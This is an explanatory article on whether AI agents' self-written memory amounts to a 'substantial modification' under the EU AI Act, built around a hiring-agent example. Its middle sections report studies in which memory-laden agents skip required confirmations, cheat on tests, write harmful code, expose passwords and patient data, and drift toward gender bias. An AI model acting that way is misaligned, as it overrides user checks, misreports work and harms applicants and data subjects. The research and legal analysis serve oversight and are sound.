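# Substantial modification under the EU AI Act and the memory that AI agents write for themselves

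## What does an agent write to itself, and what does EU law check before sale?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. For sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, it requires the company behind an AI system to show that the system meets a list of safety requirements before sale, and again after any "substantial modification". Usually a person makes such a change, for example by retraining the model or releasing a new version. AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out steps using tools such as search, files and e-mail, with little human involvement between the steps. They store text and code while they work and read it again in later sessions, and may then act differently even though nobody has altered the model or released an update. Whether that counts as a substantial modification is an open question.

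Suppose a company buys an agent to rank job applicants. The agent compares each application with the job requirements, ranks the applicants and drafts messages to them. A recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to invite. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same tasks as typical of recruitment agents, along with booking interviews through a calendar and holding a first screening conversation by chat. The firm that built the agent tested it with an empty memory, wrote its documentation and sold it. Over the next six months, the agent stores several hundred items for its own later use. Some concern the preferences of particular managers, others are instructions on how to weigh a CV, and a few are small programs. No one at the firm has read any of them. The model and version number have not changed since the sale, but an applicant who would have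 ranked third in January may rank ninth in July.

### Notes, rules and skills

Self-written memory is text or code that an agent stores during use and reads again in later sessions. This does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Each stored item is called a memory entry and can be a note, a rule or a skill.

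A note records a fact: "The manager in Lyon turned down the last four applicants who had no retail experience." A rule is an instruction that the agent writes for itself: "When two applicants score the same, put the one without a gap in employment first." A skill is a reusable procedure or program, such as a script that calculates months of work from the dates on a CV for use in the ranking. The boundaries between these are not sharp. An agent that reads the note about Lyon before ranking applicants there may rank them as if the note were an instruction. It is also hard to tell from the wording which entries matter. The tie-breaking rule about gaps, for example, would tend to count against people who had stopped work to raise children or because they were ill.

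A language model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one session to the next on its own, because its output depends on those weights and the text it is given. An agent with memory therefore needs a file or database outside the model, where it writes entries during or after a task. When the next task begins, the surrounding software loads the stored entries, or searches for those that seem relevant, and places them in the model's input along with the new application. If the entry is a skill, the agent may run the stored program directly. The experiments described next test how far these entries can shift an agent's behaviour.

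In retraining, by contrast, a developer runs the training procedure on new data to obtain new weights. A software update may leave the weights alone, but the provider's programmers change the code or the agent's standing instructions, give the result a version number and send it to customers. In both cases, someone at the provider decides to make the change and can test the result before release. An agent, however, adds a memory entry during ordinary work at one customer's premises, without anyone at the provider deciding on the entry or testing it first. Two copies of the agent sold on the same day may therefore hold quite different memories a few months later. Memory is easier to supervise than retraining in one respect, because most entries are in plain language. A person with access to the file could read them and delete one, which nobody can usefully do with a weight.

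### What the Act requires before a sale

Lawyers class the Act as product-safety law. Nannini and colleagues explain that it belongs to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for regulating goods as different as toys and lifts. Under this scheme, the manufacturer shows that the product meets the legal requirements, puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it throughout the EU.

How much a company must show depends on how the system will be used. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for general readers, describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to systems with minimal or no risk. High-risk systems are the level just below the bans, and the Act subjects them to its strictest product requirements. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs for recruitment, which is covered by point 4(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. A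 system can also be high-risk because it is a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. An agent with the same model and tools as a CV-sorting agent would normally not be high-risk if it only answered customers' questions about their orders.

The Act divides duties between two main roles, provider and deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the definitions in Article 3. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. In the hiring case, the firm that built and sold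 the agent is the provider and the company that bought it is the deployer. The applicants are neither, although they have the most to lose from a bad ranking. There may also be a fourth party, because many agents run on another company's general-purpose model. Nannini and colleagues stress that the law then regulates both the model and the system built on it, with separate duties for each. The rules on substantial modification concern the system.

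The provider also defines the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, the promotional and sales materials and the technical documentation. A sentence in a brochure can therefore help define the purpose in law. Suppose the documents for the hiring agent describe a tool that ranks applicants for shop and warehouse jobs against requirements the employer enters, for review by a recruiter. That description shapes what the provider then has to test.

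The test itself is the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing whether a high-risk system meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). For the hiring agent these would mean, among other things:

- a risk management process that looks for ways in which the ranking could harm applicants, and reduces them
- control over the quality of the data used to develop the agent, including checks for bias
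- automatic logs of the agent's operation
- human oversight, so that a recruiter can understand a ranking and overrule it
- suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

No outside inspector checks all this for a hiring agent. Under paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, the official online text of the provision, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III follow an "internal control" procedure, in which they assess their own system without a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments). Biometric systems can need a notified body, and the Commission can extend those rules to other Annex III uses, including recruitment. After the assessment, the provider draws up a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database, according to the Commission's published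 answers to questions on the Act. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years.

The assessment comes before sale because the Act follows the model of product law. At that point the provider controls the whole system and can still repair it, while the buyer and the applicants have little means of inspecting it. One assessment then covers every copy in every member state. This works well as long as the product in use is still the one the provider assessed, which is a fair assumption for a lift. The Act does not rely entirely on that assumption. Providers must run a post-market monitoring system, collecting and reviewing experience from use to spot any need for corrective action. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system also needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is roughly an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose.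 Changes to a learning system are exempt if the provider determined them in advance.

The Commission has written very little on changes that fall short of this. In its answers, it says that the evolution of an AI system has in principle no legal implications, but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate such developments and address them in their risk management. It does not say how specifically providers must anticipate these developments when they cannot know what the agent will write.

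### Where agents fit

The Act does not define agents or set separate rules for them. The European Commission considers neither necessary, because the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover agents. Article 3(1) describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The hiring agent fits this definition because it works through applications without approval at each step, infers a ranking from what it reads, and produces output that affects who gets an interview.

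Nannini and colleagues read the phrase about adaptiveness as covering the accumulation of memory. This is their interpretation, since the definition does not mention memory, but it is hard to see what would exclude it. The reading has limited consequences because the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so an agent would be an AI system with or without a memory. Accepting that an AI system can adapt after deployment also does not settle whether a given adaptation modifies it in the sense of Article 43(4).

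The Act now mentions agents by name in one place, Annex XIV, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added in July 2026. The annex lists codes for the technologies that notified bodies may be competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", and another covers machine-learning systems that learn from their environment. The codes define the competence of outside assessors and create no duties for providers. They do not affect the hiring agent, because recruitment systems go through internal control.

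The same amendment replaced only paragraph 3 of Article 43 and left paragraph 4 unchanged, so it did not settle how paragraph 4 applies to agents. Guidance has not settled this either. Nannini and colleagues reported that by early 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI, had published nothing specifically on agents or on behaviour that changes at runtime, and the European Commission describes its own thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

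### When the rules start to apply

As of October 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The original Act would have applied them to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. According to its recitals, the dates moved because technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule. Older guidance can be out of date, and the Commission's answers on agents still refer to August 2026.

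The consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the Act as a whole from 2 August 2026 and defers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. The duty to repeat an assessment is in Article 43, which belongs to Section 5, so it may already formally apply. It has no practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 and the requirements to assess it against are in Section 2. According to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties that started in August 2026 were mainly about transparency. These already cover a hiring agent that chats with applicants, whatever is in its memory.

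Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules arrive get a grace period. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of those systems only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the relevant date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends the grace period to every later unit of the same type and model, provided that the design stays the same. So if the provider sold its first hiring agent in November 2027, it could go on selling that agent to private employers without a conformity assessment. A few hundred memory entries might end the grace period if they counted as a significant change in design. The provider would presumably reply that the design includes a memory and that only the contents have changed. That seems the more natural reading of "design",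 though neither the Article nor the recital defines a significant change. To keep this issue separate from substantial modification, in the example the provider first sold its hiring agent in 2028, after a full assessment.

The next sections cover how much memory can change what such an agent does, then the legal test for a new assessment, whether a memory entry is a change to the system at all, whether the exception for pre-determined learning covers it, and how other product rules treat software that changes after sale. Later sections cover what happens when memory leads an agent into new uses and who is then responsible. The final sections apply the answers to the hiring agent and discuss how a provider or an authority would detect such a modification.

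## How much can self-written memory change an agent's behaviour?

A single note that an agent writes during harmless work can greatly change its later behaviour. In one experiment, such notes raised the share of cases in which a recent model acted without a required check from under 1% to at least 66%. Memory also makes agents more useful, which is why companies build it in. Both effects come from the same loop of acting, judging, writing and reading.

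### How an entry changes an output

Suppose the hiring agent wrote its note about Lyon after the manager there rejected the four applicants it had ranked highest out of twelve for a shop job. The agent compared its ranking with the manager's decision, concluded that it had made a mistake, looked for a reason and found that none of the four had worked in retail. Three weeks later, another job opens in Lyon. The software retrieves the note because it mentions the city, and the model ranks people without retail experience lower than it would have from the applications alone.

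The judging step matters a good deal, and the agent often has little information to judge from. Feedback is usually a decision, a rating or a failed test, with no reason given, so the lesson in the note is partly the agent's guess. The manager may, for example, have turned the four down over pay or working hours.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, express the reading half of the loop as a formula. In slightly simplified form, it is

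y ~ π(· | x, m(x, ℓ))

where x is the new request, m(x, ℓ) is whatever the software retrieves for that request after ℓ earlier interactions, π is the model and y is its response. Freezing the weights freezes π. It does not freeze y, because the retrieved material keeps changing as ℓ grows. A provider who tests the agent with an empty memory has tested π with nothing in the place of m, and customers will rarely use it that way after the first day.

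The agent can also apply a lesson outside the situation it came from. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. The agent may write too broad a note, as when a user says "go ahead, no need to check with me" during a file clean-up and the agent records "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". Or the note may keep the original limits, but the agent goes beyond them when it reads the note later. In the paper's example of a dropped condition, acting without a check is right in one context, c₀, and harmful everywhere else. An agent that keeps strictly to "act without checking in c₀" does no harm. If the note is only "act without checking", which was correct in the context where the agent wrote it, the rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a new task comes from some other context. If nine in ten tasks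 come from other contexts, the agent acts harmfully in nine tasks out of ten.

An early entry can also shape later ones. Once the Lyon note pushes applicants without retail experience down the list, the manager mostly sees and hires people who have it. The applicants who could have proved the note wrong never reach an interview, and the agent may take the hires as confirmation and write a firmer rule.

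Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed something similar in a simulated customer-service agent. They ran it for 100 rounds and asked it ten test questions after every tenth round. Its answers stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating, after which it linked refunds with good ratings. The simulation covered one scenario and used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, so it shows that one incident can have this effect but not how often this happens.

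### From verbal self-critique to memory files

Researchers were already testing this loop in 2023. Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, had an agent write a critique of a failed attempt and use it in later ones. Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, built a library of skills for the agent to reuse. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises methods like Reflexion for building the model's input anew for individual interactions, so that little knowledge accumulates over the long term.

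Later methods try to make the lessons last. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) uses a cycle of generation, reflection and curation, in which the agent attempts a task, reviews the attempt and edits a body of lessons for future use. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets the skills for building that body of lessons evolve. Its developers report that, in their own benchmarks, it reached higher training accuracy than Agentic Context Engineering with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts. ("Training" here means improving the text in the model's input.) Depending on the task, the text in these tests ran from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens (word fragments), and the upper figure is about the length of a short novel. This is awkward for a provider because the method of learning can change after sale, along with what the agent has learned.

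Commercial and open products tend to be simpler. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a memory tool that lets an agent read and write files across sessions. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer with access to files and passwords, keeps its memory in plain text files. Al-Tawaha and colleagues note that it has no search layer or summarising step between the agent and those files.

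### A recruitment agent that learned its recruiters' habits

*From Personalization to Prejudice* (Gharat, Agrawal and Patro, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the hiring case, which measured both a gain and a loss from the same kind of memory. The researchers built a recruitment agent on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of that model. They invented 1,000 recruiters and divided 10,000 job postings among them. For each posting, they drew four to ten professional biographies from an existing dataset and simulated the recruiter's choice of one. The choice depended partly on how well the biography fitted the profession and partly on the profession's shares of men and women. The agent summarised these histories of choices as memory, and could then use the summaries to rewrite the recruiter's request, search for candidates and re-rank the twenty it had found.

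Gharat and colleagues measured usefulness by comparing the agent's top five candidates with the people the same recruiter had shortlisted before. The average text similarity score was 0.41 without memory, 0.50 when memory shaped the search and 0.52 after re-ranking.

In the cleanest of several tests for bias, the agent received ten male and ten female candidates for every job, and memory could affect only the re-ranking. The test measured men's share of the total ranking weight, where each rank r had a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1), so first place counted 1, second place 0.63 and twentieth place 0.23. For recruiters whose memory recorded male selections, re-ranking raised men's share from 0.53 to 0.58. For recruiters whose memory recorded female selections, it lowered the share from 0.52 to 0.40. The pool was balanced both times, so the shift came from the memory.

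In another set-up, where memory also shaped the search, re-ranking moved the men's share by 0.07 towards whichever sex the memory favoured. When the researchers removed explicit gender markers from the memory and the biographies, the shift fell to 0.01. But words such as "actress" and "waitress" stayed in the text, and the search still favoured the sex the recruiter had chosen before.

Some of the improvement in usefulness, from 0.41 to 0.52, may simply be gender bias. Usefulness here means resemblance to earlier choices, so if a recruiter has mostly picked men, a list that leans towards men can score as more useful. Employers cannot use the results to predict how skewed their own agents will become, because the recruiters were artificial, the researchers wrote the gender lean into their histories, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. The agent's readiness to turn a pattern into a preference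 does apply more widely. In the study, 60.5% of the search instructions that it wrote for itself mentioned a preferred gender. *Memories That Discriminate*, another study of a hiring agent, argues that a model's built-in guardrails may miss such bias, especially when the memory contains no openly stereotyped phrase.

### Safety losses after harmless work

An agent's memory can change its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the work that produced it. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, for three rounds. The agent turned its experience into strategies for fixing bugs. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these strategies in its input. With the strategies, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Instructing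 the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently raised refusals only to 66.9%.

The test used one model from 2025 and compared an empty memory with a full one. Some of the fall may come from the amount of added text rather than from what the agent learned about repairing software.

Liang and colleagues tested newer models, including several from Anthropic, and had the models write their notes during scripted sessions. In the main experiment, an agent was given one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user objected in one of six ways, for example "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note. In a fresh session with that note loaded, it faced one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks in which asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Claude Sonnet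 4.6 went ahead without asking or checking in 66% to 81% of cases, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Without a note, each model did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The notes came only from coding chores, but their effect was just as harmful in everyday-life tasks.

A rating exercise covering 599 of these notes found that 93% were broader than the instruction behind them. But a note's breadth did not reliably predict how much harm followed, which makes it less likely that a person could keep an agent safe by reading its memory. Loading the full transcript of the original session instead of the note also led to unsafe actions, though usually fewer. *Recalling Too Well* similarly found that three commercial-style memory systems produced two to four times as much sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, on scientific questions as a plain chat history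 did. These comparisons suggest that condensing experience into a lesson increases its influence on the agent.

Another of Liang and colleagues' tests may be more relevant to a hiring agent. Users described a setback caused by lenient feedback, such as a failed exam, and complained that they had been reassured when they needed correction. With notes from those conversations in memory, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. If a recruiter complains that the agent was too generous to last month's applicants, the agent could save a similar note and then judge later applicants too harshly.

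More capable models are not always safer. On a benchmark where an agent can pass the tests only by cheating, notes from ten legitimate repair sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, rose only from 18% to 19%, but with the notes about lenient feedback, that model wrongly faulted sound arguments in 54% of cases. Liang and colleagues designed their safety scenarios to expose failures, loaded the relevant note every time and tested mostly models from one family. Such failures would be less common in real offices, but nobody has measured by how much.

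Skills carry their own risk because agents reuse stored programs. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks in which a program from a harmless first task might be reused in a security-sensitive second one. Averaged over eight models, the agents performed the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In roughly half of these, the program was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound program without the necessary checks. A faulty program would be a problem on its first use too, but storing it allows the fault to recur in later tasks.

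### What happens as the memory grows

An agent in use for months accumulates hundreds of memory entries, while most experiments use a handful. Counting the agent's mistakes over time would not isolate the effect of memory, because its work also changes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues illustrate this with the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the American energy company, as the company neared collapse. An e-mail agent committed more violations as the months passed, with or without memory, because the e-mails grew more sensitive.

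The researchers therefore kept the test requests constant and varied only the memory. After every 200 interactions, they copied the memory and gave the agent the same 40 requests, without letting it store anything new. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the agent's answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. Besides the Enron e-mails, the agent worked through about 4,000 artificial messages to a medical practice and about 4,000 to a university registrar, none of which was an attack. On the artificial messages, the violation rate climbed to between 0.3 and 0.5 with memory designs that search widely through old material, but stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, with a memory limited to recent items. In a typical violation, the agent gave one patient's details to another patient who had asked a similar question.

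These rates come from requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against reading them as the frequency of failures in practice. The rates also rose in a random sample of harmless requests, but they were lower.

When they shuffled the order of the messages, the rise mostly remained. The amount and content of what the agent had stored mattered more than the sequence. This suggests that early entries shouldn't be given too much importance, but the experiment replayed a fixed stream of messages, so the agent's actions could not influence what it received next. In recruitment they can, because the agent's ranking affects whom the manager meets.

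Simply adding text to an agent's memory appears to do some harm. In a further test on OpenClaw and a similar platform, the agent's memory contained a self-written work routine that could expose passwords. The researchers surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, everyday developer conversations. In all seven combinations of model and platform (the models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4), agents exposed passwords more often as the memory grew. No agent flagged the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions have less effect as other text accumulates around them, and that routine talk of configurations makes passwords seem ordinary.

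Other studies disagree about whether memory makes agents more or less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored experience from harmless tasks only, and harmful requests soon succeeded more often. No model returned to its original level of safety, and the decline continued in runs of more than 800 steps. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) reports that agents with clean memories scored about 14% better on safety than at the start. The improvement was small and the test ended after 20 sessions, but it is a reason not to assume that a growing memory always makes an agent less safe. Entries that outsiders plant on purpose are a separate and more serious danger. In the same tests, they cut the safety score to about a fifth of its starting level within five sessions.

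### Why identical copies drift apart

If the provider sells the same hiring agent to two employers, the recruiters' habits will make the copies behave differently, as happened in Gharat and colleagues' experiment. The choice of memory software also matters. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested six models with three memory systems over 100 exchanges. They rewrote some of the user's messages to include a prejudiced remark, then asked for decisions, such as a salary estimate, about people who differed in a single trait. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so equal treatment gives zero.

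Ma and colleagues inserted prejudice into about 30% of the messages. After 80 exchanges, the bias measure for DeepSeek-V3.1 had risen by 5.65 points with the memory system Mem0 and by 1.72 with another, Letta. The rise was about three times as large with Mem0, though the model and the source of bias were the same. The measure barely changed for GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. Because the researchers inserted the prejudice themselves, the experiment does not show how bias grows in ordinary use.

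No memory design has been safest on every measure. Mem0 did worst with DeepSeek in that test, but it lost the least safety in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), which measured how often agents gave in to harmful requests. The paper attributes this to Mem0 storing abstract summaries instead of detailed episodes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues, however, found more violations with designs that rely on summaries, because a summary can merge facts about different people. Their results also varied with the platform around the model. With a full memory, GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in 10% of their tests on OpenClaw and 30% on the other platform.

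For the AI Act, these findings mean that a version number is a poor guide to how a particular copy behaves after six months. Some of the measured changes concern accuracy, bias and resistance to misuse, which the first conformity assessment covers. They may also build up over hundreds of entries, with no obvious day on which the agent became a different product, although the refund case shows that a single entry can sometimes be enough. The provider could avoid the question by wiping every memory once a month, which would restore the behaviour it tested. But the employer would then lose what the agent had learned about its jobs, including what improved the agent's rankings.

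## When must a changed high-risk system be assessed again?

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines this as a change after sale that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its intended purpose. Most disputes will probably be about the word "affected" in that definition, which could cover anything from a clear breach to a slight improvement.

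### The conditions in Article 3(23)

In logical notation, the definition is

S = C ∧ A ∧ ¬F ∧ (R ∨ P)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". S is a substantial modification. C means that there is a change to the AI system, A that it comes after the system's sale or first use, F that the initial conformity assessment foresaw or planned it, R that it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, and P that it modifies the intended purpose. A change that the assessment foresaw therefore falls outside the definition, however much it alters the system. R and P are alternatives. If the provider extends its hiring agent from ranking applicants to choosing employees for promotion, the purpose changes, and a new assessment is due even if the agent is just as accurate and fair at the new task. The European Union amended other definitions in Article 3 through the Digital Omnibus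 but left this one alone.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, works through a similar case. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. He leaves four milder variants open:

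- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's own settings screen.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

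The change must be to the AI system itself, and a change in its surroundings may not be enough to require a new assessment. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risks of surgery and a second vendor's system to monitor patients afterwards. The monitoring system sets its alarm thresholds partly from the risk estimates. When the first vendor recalibrates its system, under a plan it declared in advance, the alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed the monitoring system. Patients then face a new risk, even though possibly neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

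The timing condition is usually easy to apply. "Placing on the market" means the first commercial supply of a system for distribution or use in the EU, and "putting into service" means its supply for first use. Anything the provider changes before then belongs in the first assessment. Live testing is harder to classify. Providers often send some users to a new version to compare it with the old one. Schnurr points out that this could count either as research on an unreleased version or as the use of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions, for which high-risk systems have a separate regulated procedure.

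Article 3(23) does not specify who must make the change, or even that a person must make it. Annex VII, which sets out how notified bodies assess a system, seems to allow for changes the provider did not intend. The provider must tell the notified body about changes it plans to make, and when it "otherwise becomes aware" that such changes have occurred. The next section considers whether text that an agent writes for itself counts as a change to the system.

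### The older test in product law

The concept comes from EU product law, as Recital 128 of the Act acknowledges. The European Commission set out the general version in its Blue Guide of 2022, a handbook on EU product rules that has no binding force. According to Schnurr, the Blue Guide treats a modified product as a new one if three things are true:

- The modification alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
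- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available on the market again or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

Suppose a workshop fits a used bench saw with a much stronger motor and sells it. The saw's performance has changed, its blade can do more damage and it is back on the market, so the workshop has to treat it as a new product. Replacing a worn motor with an identical one would have been a repair.

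Under the Blue Guide's parallel test for software, manufacturers can treat updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance with the applicable requirements. A hiring agent's provider could therefore fix, without a new assessment, a fault that made the agent crash on long CVs. An update that changed how the agent weighs work experience would need closer review, even if the provider released both in the same version.

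The AI Act departs from the Blue Guide in two ways. Article 3(23) omits the condition about hazard and risk and refers only to effects on compliance. Article 43(4) drops the requirement that the system be supplied again. In the European Commission's text of that provision, a new assessment is due "regardless of whether the modified system is intended to be further distributed" or stays with its current deployer. A customer's copy of an agent normally stays with that customer, so under the Blue Guide alone, a provider could have argued that the copy cannot become a new product because nobody supplies it again.

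### When is compliance "affected"?

Suppose the hiring agent's documentation sets a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference between the shares of equally qualified men and women who reach the shortlist. Tests before sale found a difference of 2 points. The provider then releases an update that the first assessment did not foresee. Whether the update affects compliance depends on how one reads the word:

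| Effect of the update | Only a breach counts | A new or greater risk counts | Any difference counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap widens to 7 points | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The gap narrows to 1 point | No | No | Yes |
| A new feature scores applicants' videos and later passes every test | No | Yes | Yes |

Requiring a breach would make the rule almost useless, because the provider would have to know the result of the new assessment before it could tell whether one was necessary. The Act also deals with known breaches separately, in Article 20, which requires a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A system with a 7-point gap needs repair more urgently than a new assessment. A new assessment is meant for cases like the video feature, which may meet every requirement, though nobody will know until someone has examined it.

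Counting any difference fits the literal wording better, because something can be affected for the better. Schnurr calls the definition "direction-neutral", though his example is a change that takes a system out of the high-risk category. He also says the compliance condition covers changes in the degree to which a system meets the requirements, which would include improvements. But under this reading, a provider that found a way to halve the gender gap would have to repeat its assessment before anyone could benefit, and might put the improvement off. The Blue Guide's treatment of maintenance would also be of little use.

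The risk-based reading is the most workable of these because it keeps the link with the established concept that Recital 128 invokes and leaves providers free to repair their systems. Schnurr's proposals for official guidance take a similar approach. He would look for new functions that bring new or heightened risks, and for significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. He also warns against a reading so broad that it discourages providers from improving their products. Several companies that would benefit from a lenient rule, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, but the argument about repairs is still sound. A stronger objection is that the legislator left the Blue Guide's words about hazard and risk out of Article 3(23), and a court could treat the omission as deliberate.

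Even on this reading, a provider cannot rely on an average improvement. The high-risk requirements cover several qualities, and an update may improve one while making another worse. Retraining could make a hiring agent more accurate overall but less accurate for applicants over 50. Memory had a similarly mixed effect in Gharat and colleagues' recruitment experiment. So the provider has to check each requirement separately, for the groups of people the system affects.

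Recital 128 refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture, but the article it accompanies requires that compliance "is affected". The Court of Justice of the EU has repeatedly held that a recital cannot justify departing from its article. If a possible effect were enough, very few updates would avoid a new assessment, since almost any change to a complex program could have side effects.

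Annex VII is another reason not to treat every possible effect as a substantial modification. A notified body that has certified a system must examine any change that "could affect" the system's compliance or intended purpose, then decide whether the change requires a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. The supplement would have no purpose if every possible effect required a new assessment. "May affect" is better read as a signal to investigate. A provider that replaces the agent's operating system should test whether the rankings and logs still work as documented, and repeat the assessment only if the tests reveal a relevant effect or cannot rule one out.

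### How much must the provider have foreseen?

Article 9 requires the provider to analyse known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and the Act often uses that phrase. Article 3(23) instead concerns changes "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". On its face, a change counts as foreseen only if the provider actually foresaw it and the assessment records it. A provider cannot later defend an unexamined change by arguing that any competent engineer would have expected it.

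The definition is less clear about how specific the record must be. A provider might record only that it may retrain the model from time to time. Or it might record that it will retrain the model every quarter on the employer's latest applications, and release the result only if the gender gap on a fixed set of test applications stays below 5 points. The provider foresees retraining in both cases, but only the second record covers what retraining may do to the rankings.

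On a literal reading, either entry is enough, because the Act's test is whether the *change* was foreseen in the assessment. Under the Blue Guide, the test is whether the altered performance, purpose or type was foreseen in the initial risk assessment, which suggests that the effects must be foreseen. Article 43(4) has a separate exception for systems that continue to learn. Schnurr similarly argues that changes to these systems must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because anything beyond those limits could create new risks. This view is more convincing for other changes too, because otherwise a provider could avoid the whole regime with one vague sentence.

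Providers therefore choose how much to cover in advance, a choice Schnurr calls strategic. A narrow assessment costs less at first but leads to more reassessments. A broad one allows more changes later, provided the evidence is equally broad. If the file allows for retraining on any employer's applications, the provider should be able to show that the agent still meets the requirements after learning from an employer with an unusual hiring history.

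A foreseen change can still be unlawful. If planned retraining pushes the gender gap to 7 points, the provider has to correct the system whether or not the retraining was a substantial modification.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the gap starts at 2 points and each of ten unplanned updates widens it by half a point. No single update looks serious, but the gap ends at 7 points. Article 3(23) refers to the *initial* assessment, which is a good argument for comparing the tenth version with the one the provider first assessed, not with the ninth. But the definition also refers to "a change" in the singular, so a provider could argue for judging each update separately. The Act contains no express check on whether a series of smaller updates has become substantial in total. Schnurr suggests that official guidance could include a periodic one, though he acknowledges that this would add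 to the burden of compliance.

### What a new assessment involves

After a substantial modification, the Act treats the system as new, and the provider must follow the assessment procedure for that type of system. A hiring agent's provider would use the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the agent complies with Articles 8 to 15, and checks that its development process and post-market monitoring match the documentation. The main burdens are testing, writing and the delay before the changed system may lawfully be used.

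The same company is also the first to decide whether a change is substantial, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it is not. A supervisory authority may disagree later, but only if it learns about the change. This weakness affects any self-assessed product, but it is greater when the product changes at the customer's premises.

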